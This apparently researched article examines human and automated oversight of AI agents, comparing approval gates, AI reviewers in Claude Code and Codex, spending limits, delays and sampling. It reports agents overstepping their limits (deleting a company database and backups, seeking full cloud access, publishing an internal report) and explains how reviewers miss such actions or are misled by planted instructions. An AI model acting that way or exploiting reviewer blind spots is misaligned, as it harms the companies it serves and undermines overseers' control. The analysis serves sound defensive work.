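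Ending a suspicious session without approval is easier to justify than resetting every password. If the agent wrongly ends one session, an employee spends a minute logging in again. If it wrongly resets the passwords of 5,000 employees and each needs 20 minutes to recover, the company loses nearly 1,700 hours of work. A company-wide reset also takes hours to complete, so waiting 15 minutes for approval adds little delay, and the agent can end the suspicious sessions in the meantime.

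Even small actions need a limit on how many an agent can take without approval. An agent that is free to isolate one laptop shouldn't be free to isolate 300 in ten minutes. When that many laptops look infected, either ransomware is spreading or a bad update has triggered false alerts, and the alerts alone may not show which. The agent could isolate the first 20 and call an analyst, who can examine one of them and decide about the rest. The analyst would have to answer within a few minutes, so a company that uses such a limit needs someone awake at all hours to take the call.

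## Using an AI model as the reviewer

An automated reviewer can answer an agent's requests within seconds at any hour, including overnight, when most companies can't keep a person on duty. Anthropic has published detailed test results for auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

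In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands while human testers refused 13.6%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, though, and an agent's mistakes are often harder to recognise.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code checks each action:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside any rule that would let almost any code run, such as one that allows every Python command.
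2. It lets through tools that only read or search.
3. It lets through edits to files inside the project folder, apart from a few protected ones. Programmers usually keep old versions of these files, so they can inspect an edit later and reverse it.
4. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewer. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
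5. If the filter flags the action, the reviewer goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

If the HR agent worked this way, it could look up an employee's record and draft a letter without review, but the reviewer would check its call to replace the employee's account number.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because Anthropic doesn't want it to be swayed by plausible reasons. For example, an agent that proposes to delete a database may say that the user already agreed.

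The reviewer doesn't see the results of tool calls either, because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a colleague's computing job, the reviewer can't check the list of jobs to see who owns it. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse at stopping agents from exceeding their instructions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

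When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This limit helps only if somebody is there to answer. In an unattended run with no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't happen, but the agent keeps working.

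### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the two stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

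The slower check can only clear actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the slower check prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action.

False alarms count towards the limit of twenty blocks. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 checks, and the user would have to answer prompts again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 checks. If a false alarm only delayed the agent by a few seconds, the lower rate would often be a bad trade, since a deleted database can do far more damage than 810 retries.

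The 17% is a rough estimate. It represents about nine of the 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A manager who tells an HR agent to "sort out her payroll problem" hasn't approved a new bank account. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

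Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* now says that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting its history, but a request that explicitly asks for that does. The reviewer's instructions already included a similar distinction in March, so stating the rule doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will apply it correctly.

What the user consented to can also become unclear when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so anything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over.

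### Does auto mode prevent harm in real work?

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and a model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

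Some users choose their mode according to the risk, which weakens the comparison. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who turns off auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the dangerous work.

This could explain the whole difference. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and 1% of the others. If 59% of manual sessions and 16% of auto mode sessions touched live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though neither mode was safer.

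Other differences could make auto mode look worse than it is. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck, so an auto mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong. Randomly assigning sessions to a mode would settle the question. Anthropic could also compare the weeks before and after 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for many people who hadn't chosen it.

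Tests with artificial attacks show that the reviewer can improve. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, inserted the attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it protects, and the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of that improvement could come from Anthropic having seen the attacks. Apollo also kept a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% of that set at first, it would now miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to get past the reviewer, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

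Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.
- An agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units that run software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
- An agent that had to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account.

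All three could have been costly, but Anthropic picked these examples and gives no count of similar actions that auto mode allowed.

Counting blocks doesn't show how well auto mode works either. About 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May include a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if each session had 26 checked actions and the false alarm rate were 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if every action were harmless.

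### When the request is ambiguous

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, called AmPermBench. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains jobs with similar names that the agent must leave alone. The researchers tested auto mode as it worked in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

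The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Overreaching actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode barely improved the overall results. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

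The file edits were a problem because files inside the test's project folder held the lists of jobs and stored data, so editing a list had the same effect as cancelling a job or deleting the data. The agent edited the files when it couldn't find the usual command, not to avoid review. A company that keeps its payroll list in a project folder would have the same problem, and should add a rule that requires a prompt before the agent edits that file.

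The misses among checked actions are harder to fix. The reviewer was more likely to stop a command that affected many items than one that named a single wrong item, though partly because the kinds of task differed. To identify a job as a colleague's, the reviewer would need the list of jobs, a tool result it never receives.

One solution is for the software around the agent to collect such facts, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, Claude Code already checks whether there are any and reports the result to the reviewer.

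Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Auto mode has also changed since April. Its reviewer now usually runs on a newer model, Sonnet 5, and has a rule against actions on a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named. These changes may have reduced the misses, but most edits inside the project folder still skip the reviewer.

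### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Anything the sandbox allows runs without review. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate AI model can decide whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI calls this feature Auto-review.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

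OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything. This access makes it more likely than Claude Code's reviewer to find out who owns a job, but also exposes it to the agent's arguments and to planted instructions.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
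|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, searching and most edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| Can the reviewer see tool results? | No | Yes, relevant ones |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row or twenty in a session, if someone can answer | Three in a row, or ten of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
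| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | At most 0.9% of those reviewed |

The error rates come from each company's own tests in spring 2026, and they don't show which reviewer is better. Artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests that users had approved and the reviewer refused. Since people often approve without reading, some of those refusals may have been correct.

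In a direct comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions planted in outside content could make an agent do serious harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Auto mode's reviewer contributed little to that result, because only 0.09% of attempts against the Claude models succeeded without it. Auto-review made a larger difference. Without it or the sandbox, 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

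OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setup for the company's own work that also relies on a sandbox. Auto-review is on, Codex has to stay inside the sandbox, and a network policy limits which sites it can reach. After GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files, OpenAI found that this happened most often when the sandbox and Auto-review were both off, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

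Trębacz and colleagues warn that people testing the reviewer sometimes misled it into approving commands. They also say the reviewer can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

### Will the reviewer make the same mistakes as the agent?

An AI reviewer is less useful when its model is similar to the agent's, because it might misread a request in the same way. In March 2026, auto mode's reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6, the same model that acted as the agent in AmPermBench.

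The 89% catch rate doesn't answer this objection, because the dangerous commands in that experiment didn't come from the agent. In real use, the reviewer has to catch actions that the agent itself produces. Auto mode did worse on those, missing 17% of the real cases and most of those in AmPermBench. These cases were probably harder for any reviewer, though, so the results are consistent with the reviewer making the same mistakes as the agent but don't prove it.

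Using a reviewer from another company may not help if it lacks the same information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. It therefore tested auto mode's design rather than the product Anthropic's customers use.

When an AI model reviewed the agent's actions, 14.8% of 682 coding tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. Some of that difference may come from the software around the agent, which differed between the two runs. In another 102 tasks, the user asked for an ordinary program that also destroyed files, and 62.7% of those ended in harm. The reviewer had read the command but not the code it would run. A person who saw only the command would have had the same problem.

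Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewer what changed. With the same two models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. Making a reviewer more suspicious without giving it this evidence worked badly. One version blocked many more harmful programs but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones that looked identical to them from the outside.

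For the bank change, likewise, a second AI reviewer would add less than a phone call to the employee.

### Who answers for the decision?

An AI reviewer can't be fired, explain itself to a court or compensate anyone. Kunsman says the person using the agent is "still responsible for what happens". That is fair if the user chose auto mode, knew its limits and can repair the damage, but less fair if an employer switched it on for everyone and the user never saw the action.

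The company should name someone to decide what the AI reviewer may approve and to check a sample of the actions it allowed. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions for the user, but the harmful mistakes will be among the actions it allowed. Even then, an AI reviewer can't replace the manager in a decision to dismiss an employee, where the law often requires a human who can change the outcome.

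### When a person should still check

Automated review is so cheap that even a poor reviewer can be worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each dangerous one costs $1,000. A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions prevents an average loss of 83 cents per action. If each check costs a cent and each false alarm ten cents, the reviewer costs about a cent per action in total. A person who catches 13.6% prevents a loss of about 14 cents per action, but ten seconds of their time at $60 an hour costs 17 cents. Even a reviewer that missed 81%, as auto mode did in AmPermBench, would prevent a loss of 19 cents per action for about three cents.

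When a mistake costs $100,000, the 17% of mistakes that the AI reviewer misses still cause an average loss of $17 per action. A person who catches half of those saves an average of $8.50 per action, which pays for eight and a half minutes of her time. If she catches only 5% of them, as the testers did, she saves $0.85, which pays for less than a minute.

This helps explain why Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its own testers performed so poorly. Unlike the testers, an engineer who gets two requests a week about a database she maintains can spend several minutes on each. Automated review of routine actions leaves her time for the important ones.

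Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

Some users already require their own approval for certain actions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people. A Claude Code user can write a rule that always prompts her before a particular command runs, and the reviewer can't approve that command for her. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is less reliable. The reviewer will block deployments while it can read that message, but compaction can remove it, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

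## Rules, limits and checks that do not stop the agent

A company can control an agent without approving each action. It can decide in advance what the agent may do, cap how much it does, delay the effects of its actions, watch it work or check the results. Developers already combine these methods. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed its work afterwards.

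| Method | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Settles a kind of action in advance | The rule is only to ask, or it covers too much |
| Spending or rate limit | Caps the harm in a given period | One permitted action does all the damage |
| Restricted access | Keeps the agent away from what it doesn't need | The agent finds another way in, or its task needs the dangerous access |
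| Delayed execution | Leaves time to cancel | Nobody looks in time, or the action is urgent |
| Staged release | Tries a change on a few people or machines first | The fault is rare, slow to appear or absent from the first group |
| Monitoring with a stop | Lets a person interrupt | The harm happens before the person notices |
| After-the-fact sampling | Finds mistakes that the agent repeats | The mistake is rare or permanent |

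### What happens when people write their own rules

Yan tested whether standing rules protect people better than prompts do. In the test, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

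Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and asked the participant about the other ten. In the third, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

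| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreaching actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. The second difference is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. It is also little evidence about reviewers that block actions themselves, such as Claude Code's auto mode. Yan's model could only allow an action or ask a person about it, and it asked about all seven overreaching actions, so people decided whether to block each one.

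The standing rules did badly mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a person when the prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under this design, a person approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, since participants didn't know what the assistant would try. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the user's own requests required. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would not have interfered with the task, because neither of the two attempts to read the data was part of it.

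It is unclear why people who had written rules then approved more at the prompts. People who chose "never" for a kind of action got no prompts about it, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That could raise the 66.8%, but it can't explain the low share of overreach blocked, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company can't find out whether its permission settings work by asking users whether they feel in control.

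Some of the overreach was fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But people with standing rules were more likely to allow each of the seven actions, including a public post that the user was travelling (48%, against 21% of those asked to approve every action individually). The study was a simulation with nothing at stake, and Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was larger, at 25 points.

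### Should policies replace prompts?

Replacing prompts with policies is a common remedy for approval fatigue, but Yan's results suggest that it helps only when the policies decide actions without asking the user. An "ask" rule is still an approval gate, even if the company has put it in a settings menu. Standing rules appeared to cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but five actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The rules themselves decided only about two actions per person. They saved an estimated 13 seconds in total, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

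A company that adopts a policy should therefore count how many of its agent's last 1,000 actions an "allow" or "never" rule would have settled. If the rules would have settled only 150, the agent would still have asked for approval 850 times, which is too many.

The experiment doesn't show that rules written by specialists fail. A payroll manager who has handled thousands of bank changes knows roughly which cases will come up, and she can write a rule narrower than "spending money". Yan suggests rules for particular recipients, amounts or purposes. After a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same colleague, software could propose a rule allowing those messages and keep asking about new recipients. The user should still have to confirm the rule.

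*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a good standard for any rule that lets an action skip review. The rule must state which cases it covers, what the software checks, which faults those checks can miss and how to reverse the result. For example, a rule might let changes to a program's documentation skip review if every file is on an approved list, but never changes to the login code. A history of reviewers agreeing with the agent isn't enough by itself to justify such a rule. When the researchers replayed records of translation work, they used their log to trace the extra disagreement with human decisions to a single rule for skipping review.

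Rules also depend on software that identifies which actions they cover. Yan built a classifier that uses a tool's name and description to predict whether the tool can, for example, delete or spend. In a simulation of "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that only to 11%, because the classifier had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. A company whose agents use 30 tools would do better to have a person label each one.

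### Limits on spending and speed

A limit works even if nobody can tell which actions are wrong. If an agent can spend at most $2,000 a day and somebody checks the payments every evening, a day's mistakes can't cost more than $2,000.

A limit on each payment is weak by itself, because someone who tricks the agent into paying a fake $6,000 invoice can split it into 12 payments of $500. Adding the daily limit would spread these over three days, and the evening check could stop them after the first four. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) describes draft rules from India's central bank that would let customers set limits per payment, per recipient and per day. Banks would also have to cap transfers during the first 24 hours after a customer activates a payment channel. The same combination would suit an agent, as long as the daily limit covers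 all of the company's agents together, since ten agents with separate $2,000 limits could lose $20,000 in a day.

Rate limits restrict how quickly an agent can do damage. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 files in under two minutes could have deleted at most 200 in that time under a limit of 100 files a minute. But a limit on the number of commands would not have helped PocketOS, the car rental software company, because a single command deleted its database and the backups. The limit should therefore count what the agent affects, such as files, records or dollars.

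### Restricted access

The surest way to prevent an agent from deleting data is not to give it access that allows deletion. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, issues access tokens for a whole account, a team's workspace, a single project or one environment within a project, such as a test copy. The agent found a token for the whole account. With a token for only the test copy, it could not have accessed the live database. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens didn't make it obvious which kind of token to choose, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

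Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. A developer who has to do this repeatedly will be tempted to grant the agent every permission.

Some tasks also need the dangerous access, such as when an HR agent updates bank details. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the password or token to a separate program, which carries out the agent's request only if it finds a valid approval or a rule that covers the case. They point out that before agents, the person who approved a code change usually also held the login used to carry it out. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without her. Tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands that can access the user's credentials, so a company that wants to keep credentials separate from the agent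 has to set that up itself.

### An hour to cancel, or a second

With delayed execution, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but the action doesn't take effect immediately. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) suggested this for transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more. The bank would hold the money for an hour, during which the customer could cancel. Transfers of this size make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money involved, so smaller payments could stay instant at little risk.

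In most of these frauds, the victim authorises the payment herself because somebody has deceived or frightened her. Another prompt would do little, since she would approve that too. An hour's delay gives her time to calm down or phone a relative.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly somebody notices. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier, and the person who receives the notification realises this after 20 minutes on average. If these times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that she cancels within *w* minutes is 1 − *e*<sup>−*w*/20</sup>:

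| Time before the action takes effect | Chance of cancelling it |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.08% |
| 1 minute | 5% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 2 hours | 99.8% |

For a $2,000 payment, an hour's hold cuts the average loss from each mistake to about $100. If one payment in 500 is wrong, the hold saves about $3.80 per payment, so it is worthwhile if delaying a correct payment by an hour costs less than that. The delay costs less for most invoices, but not for a deposit a hospital wants before admitting a patient. The Reserve Bank proposed letting customers exempt a payment or a recipient, but acknowledged that fraudsters would persuade victims to use the exemption.

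Now suppose that the agent runs a command that deletes a database within a second. The owner has less than one chance in 1,000 of stopping it, and would learn from a notification only what she has lost. The remedy is to delay the deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay, introduced after the PocketOS deletion. Even if the owner took 12 hours on average to notice, she would have a 98% chance of undoing the deletion. The old API had also made the backups appear to be gone, so Railway now delays their deletion too. Recovering the data later is much worse than cancelling the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours.

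A cancel window is useless if it closes while everybody is asleep. With a one-hour window, a payment the agent makes at 3 a.m. goes out at 4 a.m., so the hour for overnight payments should start when the office opens.

The company must also decide what happens when nobody responds. In November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules without the one-hour delay, Panda reports. Instead, a customer could name a trusted person, who would have an hour to approve any transfer above a limit the customer sets. If that person didn't answer, the bank would reject the transfer. This is an approval gate, so when nobody is paying attention it blocks correct payments, whereas a delay lets wrong ones through. In the supplier example, sending an unchecked payment costs $4 on average (one in 500 loses $2,000). Rejecting it is better only if blocking a correct payment costs less than about $4.

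Delays can also apply to only some actions. UK banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and Singapore requires at least 12 hours of extra restrictions after risky steps such as a first transfer to a new recipient. A company could similarly hold its agent's first payment to any new account and let repeat payments go through immediately.

Delay is the wrong tool when the action is urgent, as with isolating the sales laptop.

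### Trying a change on a few people first

CrowdStrike began releasing its updates in stages after one of them crashed millions of computers. An HR department can do the same with changes to its records. Suppose an agent rewrites the overtime formula for 5,000 employees. The company can apply the new formula to 50 people picked at random, then to 500 more, then to everyone else, and stop if anyone's pay is wrong.

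If the new formula underpays one employee in 50, the first group has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. The first two groups together almost certainly will, which keeps the mistake from reaching the other 4,450 employees. If the formula underpays only five people in the company, the first two groups have a 44% chance of including one, so the mistake will more likely than not reach everyone.

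A first group chosen for convenience can miss faults. If all 50 people work in the head office, their pay won't reveal a mistake in the night-shift rate. Each stage also has to last long enough for a fault to show. A mistake in overtime may appear only on the payslip at the end of the month, so one week without problems is too short a test before moving from 50 people to 5,000. The company can find faults sooner by calculating last month's pay with both formulas and checking every difference.

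### What people do when they can interrupt

The best data on monitoring in practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

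Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, though The Decoder is more sceptical of the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Nobody asked users why they interrupted the agent; Claude inferred their reasons from the sessions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, though some corrections may have stopped one. A user who interrupts often may be steering the work well and still miss a command that deletes her files.

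Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls that customers' own software had made through its API:

- **73% appeared to involve a person in some way.** Claude made this judgement too, and it sometimes saw a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Involvement also doesn't mean that the person checked the action.
- **0.8% appeared irreversible**, such as an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

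The two figures don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible calls. More than a quarter of all calls had no visible human involvement, and the irreversible calls were few enough that they could all be among these. Visible involvement was also lower for the most complex goals (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%).

Based on this study, Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, and to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The study supports the advice against requiring approvals, since people abandon them when they can, but it doesn't show that monitoring catches harmful actions. Anthropic sells the agent, and most of its evidence about monitoring comes from programming, where a test can expose a mistake before anyone relies on the work. To measure how often people catch harmful actions, Anthropic would have to plant some in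 monitored sessions, as it later did with approval prompts.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents that operate websites containing manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and overlooked the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

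A stop control must also cover everything the agent has started. The "stop switch" in India's draft rules would block new payments but leave existing recurring ones running. That makes sense for a customer's rent, but stopping an agent that has scheduled a nightly deletion should also cancel the deletion.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Checking a random sample of an agent's actions usually reveals repeated errors but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 actions a month and a reviewer checks 500 of them. If the agent gets 200 wrong because it misreads a form, she can expect to see about ten of these errors, which is enough to notice the problem and search for the other 190. If only three of the 10,000 are wrong, she has a 14% chance of seeing any of them. A company that fears a single disastrous action therefore needs another method to guard against it.

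These sums depend on the reviewer recognising a mistake when she sees one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people checking agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

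Before checking an agent's work, a reviewer should ask what she would expect to see if the agent had got it wrong, and look for that. For example, an agent that calculates leave balances might omit the days owed to people who joined mid-year. The spreadsheet would open, the formulas would run and the totals would look reasonable, so a reviewer who checked only those things would pass it, however long she spent. Working out one mid-year joiner's balance by hand would expose the mistake in a few minutes.

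## How to place review points in a workflow

A workflow can include both urgent actions and actions that shouldn't be rushed, so a company has to choose a form of review for each action. Five questions about the action are usually enough to decide.

### Listing what the agent can do

The list of actions should start from the agent's tools and access rights rather than its job description, because an agent chooses its own steps and may take some that nobody planned. Each entry should name a specific action, such as "disables an account" or "deletes a mailbox", because "handles departures" is too vague to assess. Deleting one mailbox and deleting 400 in a night should be separate entries.

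People, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving this decision to designers or operators. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives one reason in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. An AI model that rates the risk of a request may read the same text as the agent, and an attacker can write that text to make the request look routine. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules set the rating, though a model may suggest one for the rules to check.

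Cheng and Cheng would also call in a person when the model's confidence is low. That is a useful extra trigger, but high confidence shouldn't cancel a required review, because an agent that an attacker has deceived may be very confident.

### Five questions about each action

1. **Does law or fairness require a person?** If so, a person decides, and the other questions only help to make the wait less harmful.
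2. **Can somebody undo it before it does harm?** The company should be able to name that person and say how long she has.
3. **How far does it reach?** The count should include everything the agent does in a day, and what other agents do with the same tool.
4. **How soon does delay do harm?** An idle agent is rarely a harm in itself. Anthropic says that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, but that figure doesn't show how many of the waiting tasks were urgent.
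5. **Could a reviewer tell a good request from a bad one?** The company should write down something she would see in a bad request and not in a good one. If it can't think of anything, the gate will only add delay until she gets better evidence, such as a phone call to the employee.

For actions that don't legally need a person, the answers about undoing and delay mostly determine the form of review:

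| Can somebody undo it in time? | Would an hour's wait do harm? | Form of review |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent acts, and a person checks a sample |
| Yes | Yes | The agent acts, and a person promptly confirms or reverses it |
| No | No | Approval gate |
| No | Yes | The agent takes a smaller, reversible step, and a person approves the rest |

Actions that affect many people or records call for more caution. Correcting one employee's address is easy to undo, but an agent about to correct 5,000 addresses should hold the batch for approval or release it in stages.

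The last row is the hardest because the company has to find the smaller step. There often is one. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment without returning the money, and a security agent can block a server's connections to one suspicious address without cutting the server off. If there is no smaller step, the company needs either a reviewer on call who can answer within minutes or a standing rule that decides the case.

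Some harms are too serious for any of these forms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if a harm is irreversible and larger than the company can tolerate, detecting it afterwards is not enough. The company must either withhold the permission from the agent or route the action through a separate authorisation process that the agent doesn't control. An ordinary gate is weaker, because if an agent proposes ten ruinous actions over several years and the reviewer catches 80% of them, two still go through.

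The reviewer must be able to answer the fifth question and have the authority to refuse, and should not be the person who wants the action. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) adds that an agent asking someone for approval doesn't show that the person is allowed to give it, so the software has to check who can approve what. Refusing one request may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting reviewers pause the whole workflow, revoke the agent's access to a tool and roll back actions that haven't yet taken effect.

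### If nobody answers

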